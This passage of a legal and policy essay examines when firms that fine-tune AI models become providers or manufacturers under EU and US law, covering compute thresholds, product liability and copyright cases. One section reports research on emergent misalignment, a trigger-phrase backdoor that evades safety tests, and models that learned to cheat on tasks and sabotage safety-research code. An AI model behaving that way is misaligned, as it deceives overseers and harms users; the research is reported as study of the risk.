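Many developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, which can make the rule stricter for firms that build on them. If a base model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate it has to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴, so 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning, 5% of the original compute, makes it a provider. This probably affects poorly documented open models most, since developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights.

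The other kind of secrecy was Cursor's failure to disclose that its model was built on Kimi. If Fynn had not looked at the network traffic, nobody outside the companies involved would have known there were two models to compare, so nobody could have worked out a ratio. The Commission's template for the public summary of training content has a field for the names of any models that the new one derives from, but only providers have to publish a summary. A company that retrains Kimi as heavily as Cursor did has to name it, while a company that fine-tunes Kimi lightly and sells it under a new name is below the threshold and does not have to name it under this chapter of the Act.

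If a base developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission treats the second firm as the model's provider, even if that firm changed none of the weights.

### Six thousand examples

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, but it is less plausible that one below the threshold won't. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this doubt. It describes how training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour in general.

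Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, through OpenAI's API, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. All the data was about programming. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about unrelated topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, praising dictators, proposing that AI should enslave humans, or giving harmful advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

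Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, as did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In another version, the insecure code appeared in training only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

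If each exchange was 500 tokens long, the data set contained 3 million tokens. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.00002% of the original compute. The Commission's threshold is more than 1.6 million times higher.

A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates of up to about 50% with a newer OpenAI model. Other groups have found the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical, financial and sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found some effect even in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced the effect with reinforcement learning too, and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo it.

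Cursor relied most on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found ways around its tasks during training, in one case recovering a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Cursor says it caught Composer's workarounds with monitoring tools, and nothing suggests that Composer behaves badly in general. Still, a regulator who knew only the compute ratio could not tell whether to check for such behavior.

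This evidence against the one-third rule has limits. The most striking rate comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect. The fine-tuning also didn't make GPT-4o more capable, and a chatbot that sometimes makes menacing statements is not obviously a systemic risk. But the legal test covers changes in systemic risk as well as in capabilities, and a disposition to deceive or sabotage would matter a lot in a highly capable model. Compute is a fair proxy for how much a modifier has taught a model but a poor one for how much the model's behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning with little compute can also weaken the safeguards that developers build in.

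### Why the Commission chose a ratio

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" in the same guidelines, but chose it because a firm can estimate it fairly easily and before starting work. A test of capabilities or behaviour would require every modifier to run evaluations, which could cost a small firm far more than the fine-tuning did.

It made the threshold relative to treat large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of text takes more operations if the model has more weights, so the same modification would exceed a fixed FLOP threshold on a large model and fall below it on a small one. With a ratio, the number of weights cancels out.

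The amount of training data doesn't cancel out, however. Kimi K2 and K2.5 have the same number of active weights, but K2.5 was trained on twice as many tokens. A firm that trained either one on 7 trillion further tokens would use 47% of the original compute with K2 and 23% with K2.5, so it would become a provider only if it used K2. More generally, the more compute went into training the base model, the more a firm can use to modify it before reaching the threshold. If Cursor had used the same 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its ratio would have been 17%.

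The European Commission expected few modifiers to reach the one-third threshold at first and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". It says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the vast majority can build on existing models without excessive burden. Eight months after the guidelines came out, Composer 2 had reached nine times that threshold. One product doesn't make the expectation wrong. But heavy reinforcement learning on a downloaded model is an obvious strategy for a firm with money and customers but no large model, and others will probably follow it.

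The best argument for the high threshold is that a lower one would achieve little. If a firm became a provider by training an ordinary model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it would owe a description of the modification, a copyright policy and a summary of its data. None of these duties would require it to test the model on questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Testing is compulsory only for models with systemic risk, so a high threshold does the most harm there. The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative, and the real test is whether the modification causes a significant change, so the Commission could in principle pursue a small modification with serious effects. Modifiers have little warning of this because the Commission's FAQ mentions only the one-third figure.

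### Fixed lines in American law

California's legislature set absolute thresholds in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of its own. Below those thresholds, the fine-tuned copy would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against critical harms from it. Someone would therefore always have been responsible, which isn't true under the European rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

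SB 53, which he signed in 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no separate figure for fine-tuning. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A company that lightly fine-tunes a huge model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the law requires the developer itself to have used that much compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to largely follow California's definitions. The version that legislators first passed also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if that training cost more than $5 million.

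| Rule | What it measures | Line | Composer 2.5, by the estimates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modification, relative to the original | One third | Over, at about 5.7 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning of a model that itself took over 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | Outside, because Kimi is too small a base |
| SB 53 | The developer's own training, in all stages | 10²⁶ | Under, at about a third of the line |

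Under all the American versions, Cursor could have retrained Kimi as it did without any duties as a developer. That may change, because Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, on ten times the compute. If it meant ten times Composer 2.5's total, that would be nearly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, well over California's line. The European ratio wouldn't apply, since a model trained from scratch has no base model. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and the tool is now called Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

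### Regulating upstream or downstream

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider whether regulators should impose duties directly on modifiers. They see a gap in rules that bind only the original developer, because a modifier can make a model more capable or remove its protections. But modifiers are numerous, varied and increasing, so direct duties would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. The paper's main alternative is to make original developers responsible for limiting what modifiers can do, for example by restricting the kinds of fine-tuning they offer. Governments could also clarify how accident law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. The three expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and that rules on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an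 unacceptable level.

The upstream approach suits fine-tuning through an API. OpenAI could in principle have screened the 6,000 insecure examples, or tested the resulting model before letting anyone use it. The approach suits Kimi badly, because once a company has published a model's weights, it can't inspect what others train into them and can only choose whether to publish the next model. Only someone downstream can test modifications of open models.

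*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier GovAI paper, recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and choosing safeguards on the basis of other evidence. For modifiers, this would mean keeping the Commission's one-third threshold as one trigger and adding a second, based on a short set of behavioural tests, for models with systemic risk. Firms would run the tests on any fine-tuned model they intend to sell, however little compute the fine-tuning took. Testing would take more work than calculating compute, but only firms that modify the most capable models would have to do it. The tests would also have had a reasonable chance of catching the insecure-code model, though not the version with a trigger phrase.

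## A fine-tuned product that injures someone

A firm can fall far below the EU's compute threshold and still have to pay damages when its model injures someone. Courts decide these cases under product liability law, which treats modified products quite differently in Europe and the United States.

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a general-purpose language model. A firm in Vienna fine-tunes it on questions and answers from health forums and, in March 2027, starts selling the result under its own name as a health adviser app. Helena, who is 61 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks the app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It tells her that a week of it is fine. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Helena doesn't read the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet, which warns of this, and she spends three weeks in hospital.

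### Is bad advice a defective product?

In the European Union, her claim would rest on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

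The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. According to its explanatory recitals, this includes AI systems that customers reach over the internet, and an AI system's provider under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. Helena could recover her medical costs and lost earnings, along with compensation for pain as far as Austrian law allows it. If the app had given her bad tax advice instead, she would have no claim under these rules, because they don't cover purely financial losses.

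The firm's first defence would be that it only gave her information. Under the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the content of e-books or media files. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in a 2021 case from Austria. A newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

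Helena has a decent answer. The column was fixed text that a person had written, whereas the app produced its reply by running, and the recitals describe software as a product that can cause damage through its execution. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. If a court treated every chatbot's output as mere information, little would remain of the rule that AI systems are products. Still, the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this, and an app that only gives health advice is closer to the newspaper than a robot would be.

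If the app is a product, it is defective when it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A judge would consider how the firm presented the app, how people could be expected to use it and what its users particularly need. People on blood thinners are obvious users of a health adviser. A notice that the app "does not give medical advice" wouldn't help the firm much because, under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

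### How a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. To decide whether a modification is substantial, a court first turns to the product-safety rules for that kind of product, which for a high-risk AI system would mean the AI Act's definition. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions much like the Blue Guide's:

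- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it alters the kind of danger the product poses, adds a new danger or makes the product riskier.

The recitals join similar conditions with "or", so a new function or a new risk profile would be enough on its own. The article should prevail, which makes this threshold harder to cross than it would be under the recitals.

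The Viennese firm probably crosses the threshold. Suppose that the laboratory's original model, given Helena's question 100 times, told her to ask a pharmacist 95 times, and the fine-tuned version did so only 20 times. Fine-tuning would then have increased the risk. The purpose has also narrowed from general assistance to health advice. The firm could argue that the laboratory's risk assessment covered medical questions, but foreseeing occasional questions about drugs is different from foreseeing a product made only to answer them.

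The threshold hardly matters for this firm, though, because the Directive also defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product or puts their own name or trademark on one. The firm did both, so it would be liable even if its fine-tuning had changed almost nothing.

The threshold matters more for someone who changes a product without rebranding it. Suppose a clinic in Graz buys the health adviser and keeps its name. To relieve its overloaded phone line, the clinic adds a standing instruction telling the app to answer drug questions directly and stop referring patients to staff. If a patient is then injured, the clinic's liability as a manufacturer depends on whether that instruction was a substantial modification. It plausibly was, because it increased the risk and the app no longer performs as its maker intended. If the clinic had only changed the colours and the opening hours, it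 would owe nothing under the Directive, although it might still be liable for negligence under Austrian law.

### A defence designed for machines

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is related to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works well for physical goods. If a workshop converts a delivery van to electric power and the driver's airbag later fails, the workshop can show that it never touched the airbag.

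It's much harder to say what a "part" of a language model is. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and even a small set of added weights can influence any answer. In the GPT-4o experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code changed the model's answers on unrelated subjects. A modifier who says it trained the model only on sports injuries has therefore not shown that the model's answers about blood thinners were unaffected.

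The modifier's best evidence would be a comparison of the original and modified models. If both give the dangerous answer about equally often, the modification probably did not cause the problem. Whether this means the problem lies in a "part" that the modification did not affect is a new legal question, and the modifier has to prove that it does.

The defence is also available only to someone liable as a modifier. A firm that is a manufacturer because it developed the app or put its name on it probably could not use it. The Viennese firm would therefore be liable for a mistake that the laboratory's model already made before the firm fine-tuned it.

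### When the laboratory is liable too

The laboratory made a component, which under the Directive can be intangible. A component's manufacturer is liable if the component is defective and made the finished product defective. The laboratory's liability therefore depends on where the dangerous answer came from, not on the size of the firm's modification.

| Why the app gave the dangerous answer | The Viennese firm | The laboratory |
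|---|---|---|
| The original model already gave it | Liable | Liable, if the model was defective for that reason |
| The forum data taught it | Liable | Probably not, because the defect didn't exist at release |
| The firm instructed the app to leave out cautions | Liable | Not if it proves that the app's design caused the defect |
| The original model gave it, and a non-commercial open-source project had made that model | Liable | Outside the Directive |

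The laboratory that made the original model can therefore still be liable when the modifier is liable too. It has to prove that it isn't, for instance with records of how the model behaved on the day of release.

The open-source exclusion in the last row covers only free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify, but a company that gives its weights away may not, because a free product can still be a commercial one. The recitals give the example of goods that a firm hands out in a sponsoring campaign, and a laboratory that releases weights to attract customers for its paid hosting is doing something similar. Many open-weight licences also restrict what people may do with the model, whereas the recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

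If the exclusion does apply, the firm that built the model into its app is liable for the model's defects and the model's maker is not. A developer's choice between a university's model and a company's therefore affects whether anyone else shares that liability.

Under the Directive, a product is within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to a modification, and an open licence gives everybody permission to modify. If this counts as consent, the laboratory loses its most useful defence, because a manufacturer can't argue that a defect arose after release if a substantial modification within its control caused it. The recitals provide some protection, since a manufacturer does not consent to others' additions merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them, but an express licence goes further. Even so, a court might well hesitate to find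 that a laboratory controlled fine-tuning it did not know about. The laboratory would find it difficult to deny control over fine-tuning through an API, which runs on its own servers.

If the laboratory released its model in 2025, it could also argue that the 1985 rules apply to the model, while the new rules apply to the app, which appeared in 2027. If the laboratory is outside the EU, Helena can also sue whoever imported the component or acts as the laboratory's authorised representative.

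### What Helena has to prove

She does not have to prove how much each company contributed. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so she can recover the whole loss from either one. If her losses come to €200,000 and the Viennese firm has gone bankrupt, the laboratory owes her the full amount, even if a judge would have assigned it a tenth of the blame. The company that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the other under national law.

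The shares matter in this later dispute, and a small firm may do badly in it. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability. The disclaimer has no effect on Helena, because no contract can limit her rights under the Directive, but it may well prevent the firm from recovering anything from the laboratory. The EU expressly allows a manufacturer to agree to waive its claim against a software supplier that is a small business. It had tiny suppliers and large manufacturers in mind, but in the market for language models the supplier is often the larger company.

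Helena still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be a tall order for a patient facing two AI companies, so the Directive gives her several kinds of help:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as its training data and test results. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
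- The court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or failed to keep logs that the law required.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't need to explain how the AI works.

The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the firm itself knew. A firm that fine-tunes a model in 2027 could hardly claim that the side effects of fine-tuning were undiscoverable, because researchers had been publishing on them for years.

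If an outsider contributes to the harm, for instance a hacker who exploits a weakness in the app, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. But a court may reduce or refuse Helena's compensation if it finds that she was at fault for ignoring the leaflet. The Directive sets no percentage of fault at which she would lose all compensation.

### Late national laws

A directive works through national legislation, which was due by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

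Germany's parliament passed the new law in the second week of October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government still hadn't put a bill before parliament.

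If Austria hasn't implemented the Directive when Helena is injured, she can't sue the firm under it, because a directive binds governments, not private companies. She would have to sue under the existing Austrian statute, which dates from a time when lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Austrian judges would have to interpret that statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If her claim still failed, she might have one against the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

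National versions will also differ a little. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof. This would help claimants, but Lanphear and colleagues doubt whether the Directive permits it. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect could not have been discovered, as the Directive allows.

Other laws govern harm that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination or losses from bad tax advice, and they often require proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist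 allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The same injury in an American court

American product liability is mostly state law, so the result would depend on where Helena lived. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and lawyers. The Restatement defines a product as a tangible thing, but includes other things if the way people distribute and use them is similar enough to that of tangible things.

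The American case *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) resembles the horseradish case. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in California held that the ideas and information in a book are not a product, although it suggested in passing that software might be one.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expression in the conversations. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January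 2026.

Helena would have to describe her injury as the result of the product's design. If she says "the app gave me a wrong answer," it sounds like a complaint about content. On the same facts, she would have a much better chance if she said that the firm sold a health adviser that didn't check for drug interactions, and trained it on data that made it less cautious.

### The component supplier's threshold

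In the United States, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product and the integration made the product defective. Substantial participation is a contribution threshold with no numerical cutoff. A supplier that helps design the finished product may meet it, but one that only makes a part to the buyer's specifications does not.

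The rule protects suppliers of general-purpose materials, who can't investigate every use. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that made jaw implants, and the implants broke down inside patients. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that DuPont was not liable, since Teflon was safe for many purposes and the implant maker had chosen to use it in implants.

A laboratory that publishes open weights and never hears from the Viennese firm is in much the same position as DuPont. If its engineers had helped the firm choose the forum data and tune the app's tone, the laboratory would have substantially participated in integrating the model into the app. In *Garcia* the judge allowed a claim against Google on this theory, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Google took part in integrating its models into Character.AI.

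One weakness of the Teflon comparison is that the implant maker could test Teflon. Williams and colleagues note that original developers are unlikely to predict every risk of later modifications, which supports the component rule. But they add that the firms making the modifications may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks themselves. If neither side could have found the problem, protecting the supplier leaves the loss with the firm that knew less about the model.

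### When a later change releases the maker

In many American states, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone else substantially altered the product after sale and that the alteration caused the injury. The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastic-moulding machine came with a safety gate, and a factory cut a hole in the gate to suit its production. A young worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. The court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, because it had sold a safe machine.

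This could be decisive for the laboratory. If its original model reliably sent people on warfarin to a pharmacist, the fine-tuning looks like the hole in the gate. The Directive would often lead to the same result, because the defect didn't exist when the laboratory released the model. But the burden of proof differs. In Europe the laboratory must prove that the defect came later, whereas in many American states the claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker.

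The defence has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a guard had been removed from a meat grinder, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn about the dangers of an alteration it can foresee. Courts in some other states also ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration itself. A laboratory that publishes weights so that others can fine-tune them can foresee that they will. It might therefore owe users a clear warning that fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training, even if it was not liable to Helena for the design.

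### One verdict, four bills

Now suppose a jury finds both companies liable and puts Helena's losses at $1 million. Jurors assign percentages of fault by considering how each party behaved and how strongly that behaviour was connected to the harm. They don't consider computing power. This jury finds Helena 49% at fault for ignoring the leaflet, the firm 36% and the laboratory 15%.

Her award falls by her own share, to $510,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its percentage. Under joint liability, she can collect the full $510,000 from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Each company ends up paying the same amount under both systems unless one of them can't pay.

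| Outcome | The firm pays | The laboratory pays | Helena bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helena 49% at fault, both companies solvent | $360,000 | $150,000 | $490,000 |
| Same, firm bankrupt, several liability | $0 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Same, firm bankrupt, joint liability | $0 | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| Helena 51% at fault, state with a majority bar | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Helena 51% at fault, state without one | $350,000 | $140,000 | $510,000 |

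For the rows at 51%, the jury puts the firm at 35% and the laboratory at 14%, and both companies can pay.

The majority bar is part of modified comparative fault, the system in most states. In Texas, a claimant who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing. In Tennessee, a claimant who is exactly 50% responsible also recovers nothing. California and New York have no such bar, so a claimant who is 90% at fault can still recover a tenth of the damages. Raising Helena's share of fault from 49% to 51% costs her $20,000 in California or New York and $510,000 in Texas.

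It's hard to defend a rule that lets two percentage points decide so much, since no jury can measure fault that finely. Its supporters say that someone who is mostly to blame for her own injury shouldn't be able to make others pay for it. But the rule treats a claimant at 51% the same as one at 99%, and some states don't tell jurors what happens if they put her share above the threshold. Defence lawyers have good reason to spend most of the trial arguing about the leaflet.

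States also differ on whose fault they compare with the claimant's. Most add up the defendants' fault, so Helena could recover because her 49% is less than the companies' combined 51%. In ordinary negligence cases, Wisconsin compares her with each defendant separately. Her 49% is more than the firm's 36% and the laboratory's 15%, so she would recover nothing from either. Separate comparison is worse for injured people when more companies are behind an AI product, because each company's share of the fault is likely to be smaller.

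Many states have a second threshold, which decides whether a defendant is jointly liable. In Texas a defendant generally has to be more than 50% responsible, so neither company would have to pay the other's share. In Illinois the threshold is 25%, so the firm, at 36%, would be jointly liable for the whole award. The laboratory would be jointly liable for past and future medical bills, but would owe only its 15% share of the rest. These rules protect wealthy defendants who contributed little to the harm, as a large laboratory often will have when a small firm has fine-tuned its model.

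Some states also let the jury allocate fault to a party who isn't in court. If Helena couldn't sue the laboratory because it was abroad, the jury might still assign it 15% of the fault, and under several liability she would lose that $150,000. In the EU she could recover it from the firm.

### Bills that would say when a deployer counts as a developer

American courts developed these rules in cases about machines and materials. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write some of them into federal law. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

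The bill would probably change little for the Viennese firm, because on most readings, turning a general model into a health adviser is a substantial modification. The clinic in Graz would face greater legal risk if it were in Ohio, since its one-sentence instruction might make it a developer under federal law.

Colorado used a similar idea for a different purpose. Its 2024 AI law, which the legislature has since revised, counted anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as a developer. It defined such a modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Fine-tuning that made a health adviser less reliable about drug interactions would not have met that definition unless the danger fell on a protected group. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so an injured user could not have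 sued under it.

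## An unlawful output prompted by a user

Users sometimes ask an AI for something the law restricts, such as the lyrics of a copyrighted song or a fake nude of a real person. The company behind the model can then argue that the user made the output. A German court rejected that argument in November 2025.

GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics or chorus, and then for its verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web. It reproduced five of the songs largely intact and mixed real lines with invented ones in the other four, according to LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). For "36 Grad", ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus exactly and made up a verse.

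Munich's Regional Court found infringement for all nine songs. For Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 accurate words were enough. The judges considered only whether the song's creative elements were still recognisable in the answer, not how much of the answer the real lyrics filled.

### Who controlled the copying

According to the law firm Heuking (2025), OpenAI argued that the person who typed the prompt had produced the output. To decide who made a copy, German courts borrow a concept from criminal law and ask who had control over the act. The Munich judges found that OpenAI had control because it had designed the models, chosen the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them. The models had memorised the lyrics so well that they reproduced them in response to a simple question. The prompts contained none of the lyrics, so the content came from the models, and the user only triggered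 the copying.

German law treats the user of an online radio recorder as the person who makes the recording. OpenAI argued that its users likewise make its models' outputs, but the court said the models are not recording devices. A recorder copies whatever the user selects, whereas the models already contained the lyrics before any user prompted them.

Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that a company can lose control of an output if the user has "provoked" it. The clearest case would be a user who pastes in a song and asks for it back. Some of GEMA's lawyers went a little beyond simple questions by using customised versions of ChatGPT with a standing instruction that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them completely. But the instruction contained no lyrics, so it could only draw out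 what the model already held.

OpenAI had also infringed the right to make a work available to the public. The user hardly matters for this infringement because, under EU law, it is enough that people can access the work, whether or not anyone does.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The ruling isn't final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches a protected text or refers to it.

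### The same prompt 176 times

The same Munich court returned to the question of provocation in July 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. This time GEMA's side entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (LG München I, 2026). Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from, and it sued over the one in which the copying was clearest.

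The court still held Suno responsible. GEMA's claim was about the music, and the prompts gave no melody, harmony or rhythm. Repeating the prompts did not steer the output, because the system draws from the same probabilities each time if the prompt and weights stay the same. A user steers the output by changing the prompt between rounds to bring the result closer to the original.

The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly when it refused to treat Jason Allen's 624 prompts as control over his picture. But Allen changed his prompts as he went, so the Munich judges might have thought he steered the output more than GEMA did.

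The court found the likeness too close for chance, although a result that turns up once in hundreds of attempts looks more like an accident than a stored copy. It reasoned that even a rare match would reach the public, because Suno had about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. It also noted that people commonly used Suno to make cover versions by pasting in known lyrics. The Suno ruling was also not final when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported it on the day it was issued.

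### Ultraman, brought in by the users

Chinese courts have considered a case in which the users supplied the protected material. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* describes a 2024 ruling in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for infringement because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The ruling resembles the later Munich rulings.

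The Hangzhou platform, by contrast, let users train a LoRA, a small add-on set of weights that adapts a base model to a subject or style. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model, adjusted the training settings and received an add-on for generating images of him. The user could then publish the add-on for others, who only had to type a prompt to generate their own.

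The rights holder wanted the court to treat the platform as the infringer. The Hangzhou Internet Court instead found contributory infringement, meaning the platform had helped its users infringe, and awarded 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 requested. An appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

The platform lost because the appeal judges found that it had constructive knowledge (it ought to have known, even if nobody there did) and had not taken effective steps to prevent the training. Ultraman is famous, and the site displayed AI-generated pictures under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" on its home page, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025). Chinese courts also hold a service to a higher standard of care when it profits directly from what its users do, and this platform earned money from the making of such models.

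In November 2025, a Shanghai court reached the opposite result in a similar case. A user had trained and published add-ons that drew Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the court held the user liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement. The two platforms seem to have contributed much the same thing, a base model and the tools to adapt it, but the cases differed in how obvious the infringement was and what each platform had done about it.

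The Shanghai approach makes a platform's liability depend partly on its paperwork and vigilance, which are easier to prove than how much it contributed to the output. But a complaints form doesn't stop anybody from training an add-on, so this approach could leave rights holders pursuing individual users. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes two approaches in Chinese courts, one of which weighs the provider's fault and its control over user inputs and the resulting outputs.

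### The American test for immunity

In the United States, a website that faces a defamation or fraud claim over its users' posts usually relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat the site as the publisher of information that someone else provided. (The immunity doesn't cover federal intellectual-property claims, so it would not have helped OpenAI with song lyrics.)

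The law defines a provider as anyone who is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A site can therefore be a co-provider of a user's post and lose its immunity. Taken literally, "in part" would cover a site that offered a spell-checker, so courts had to set a threshold.

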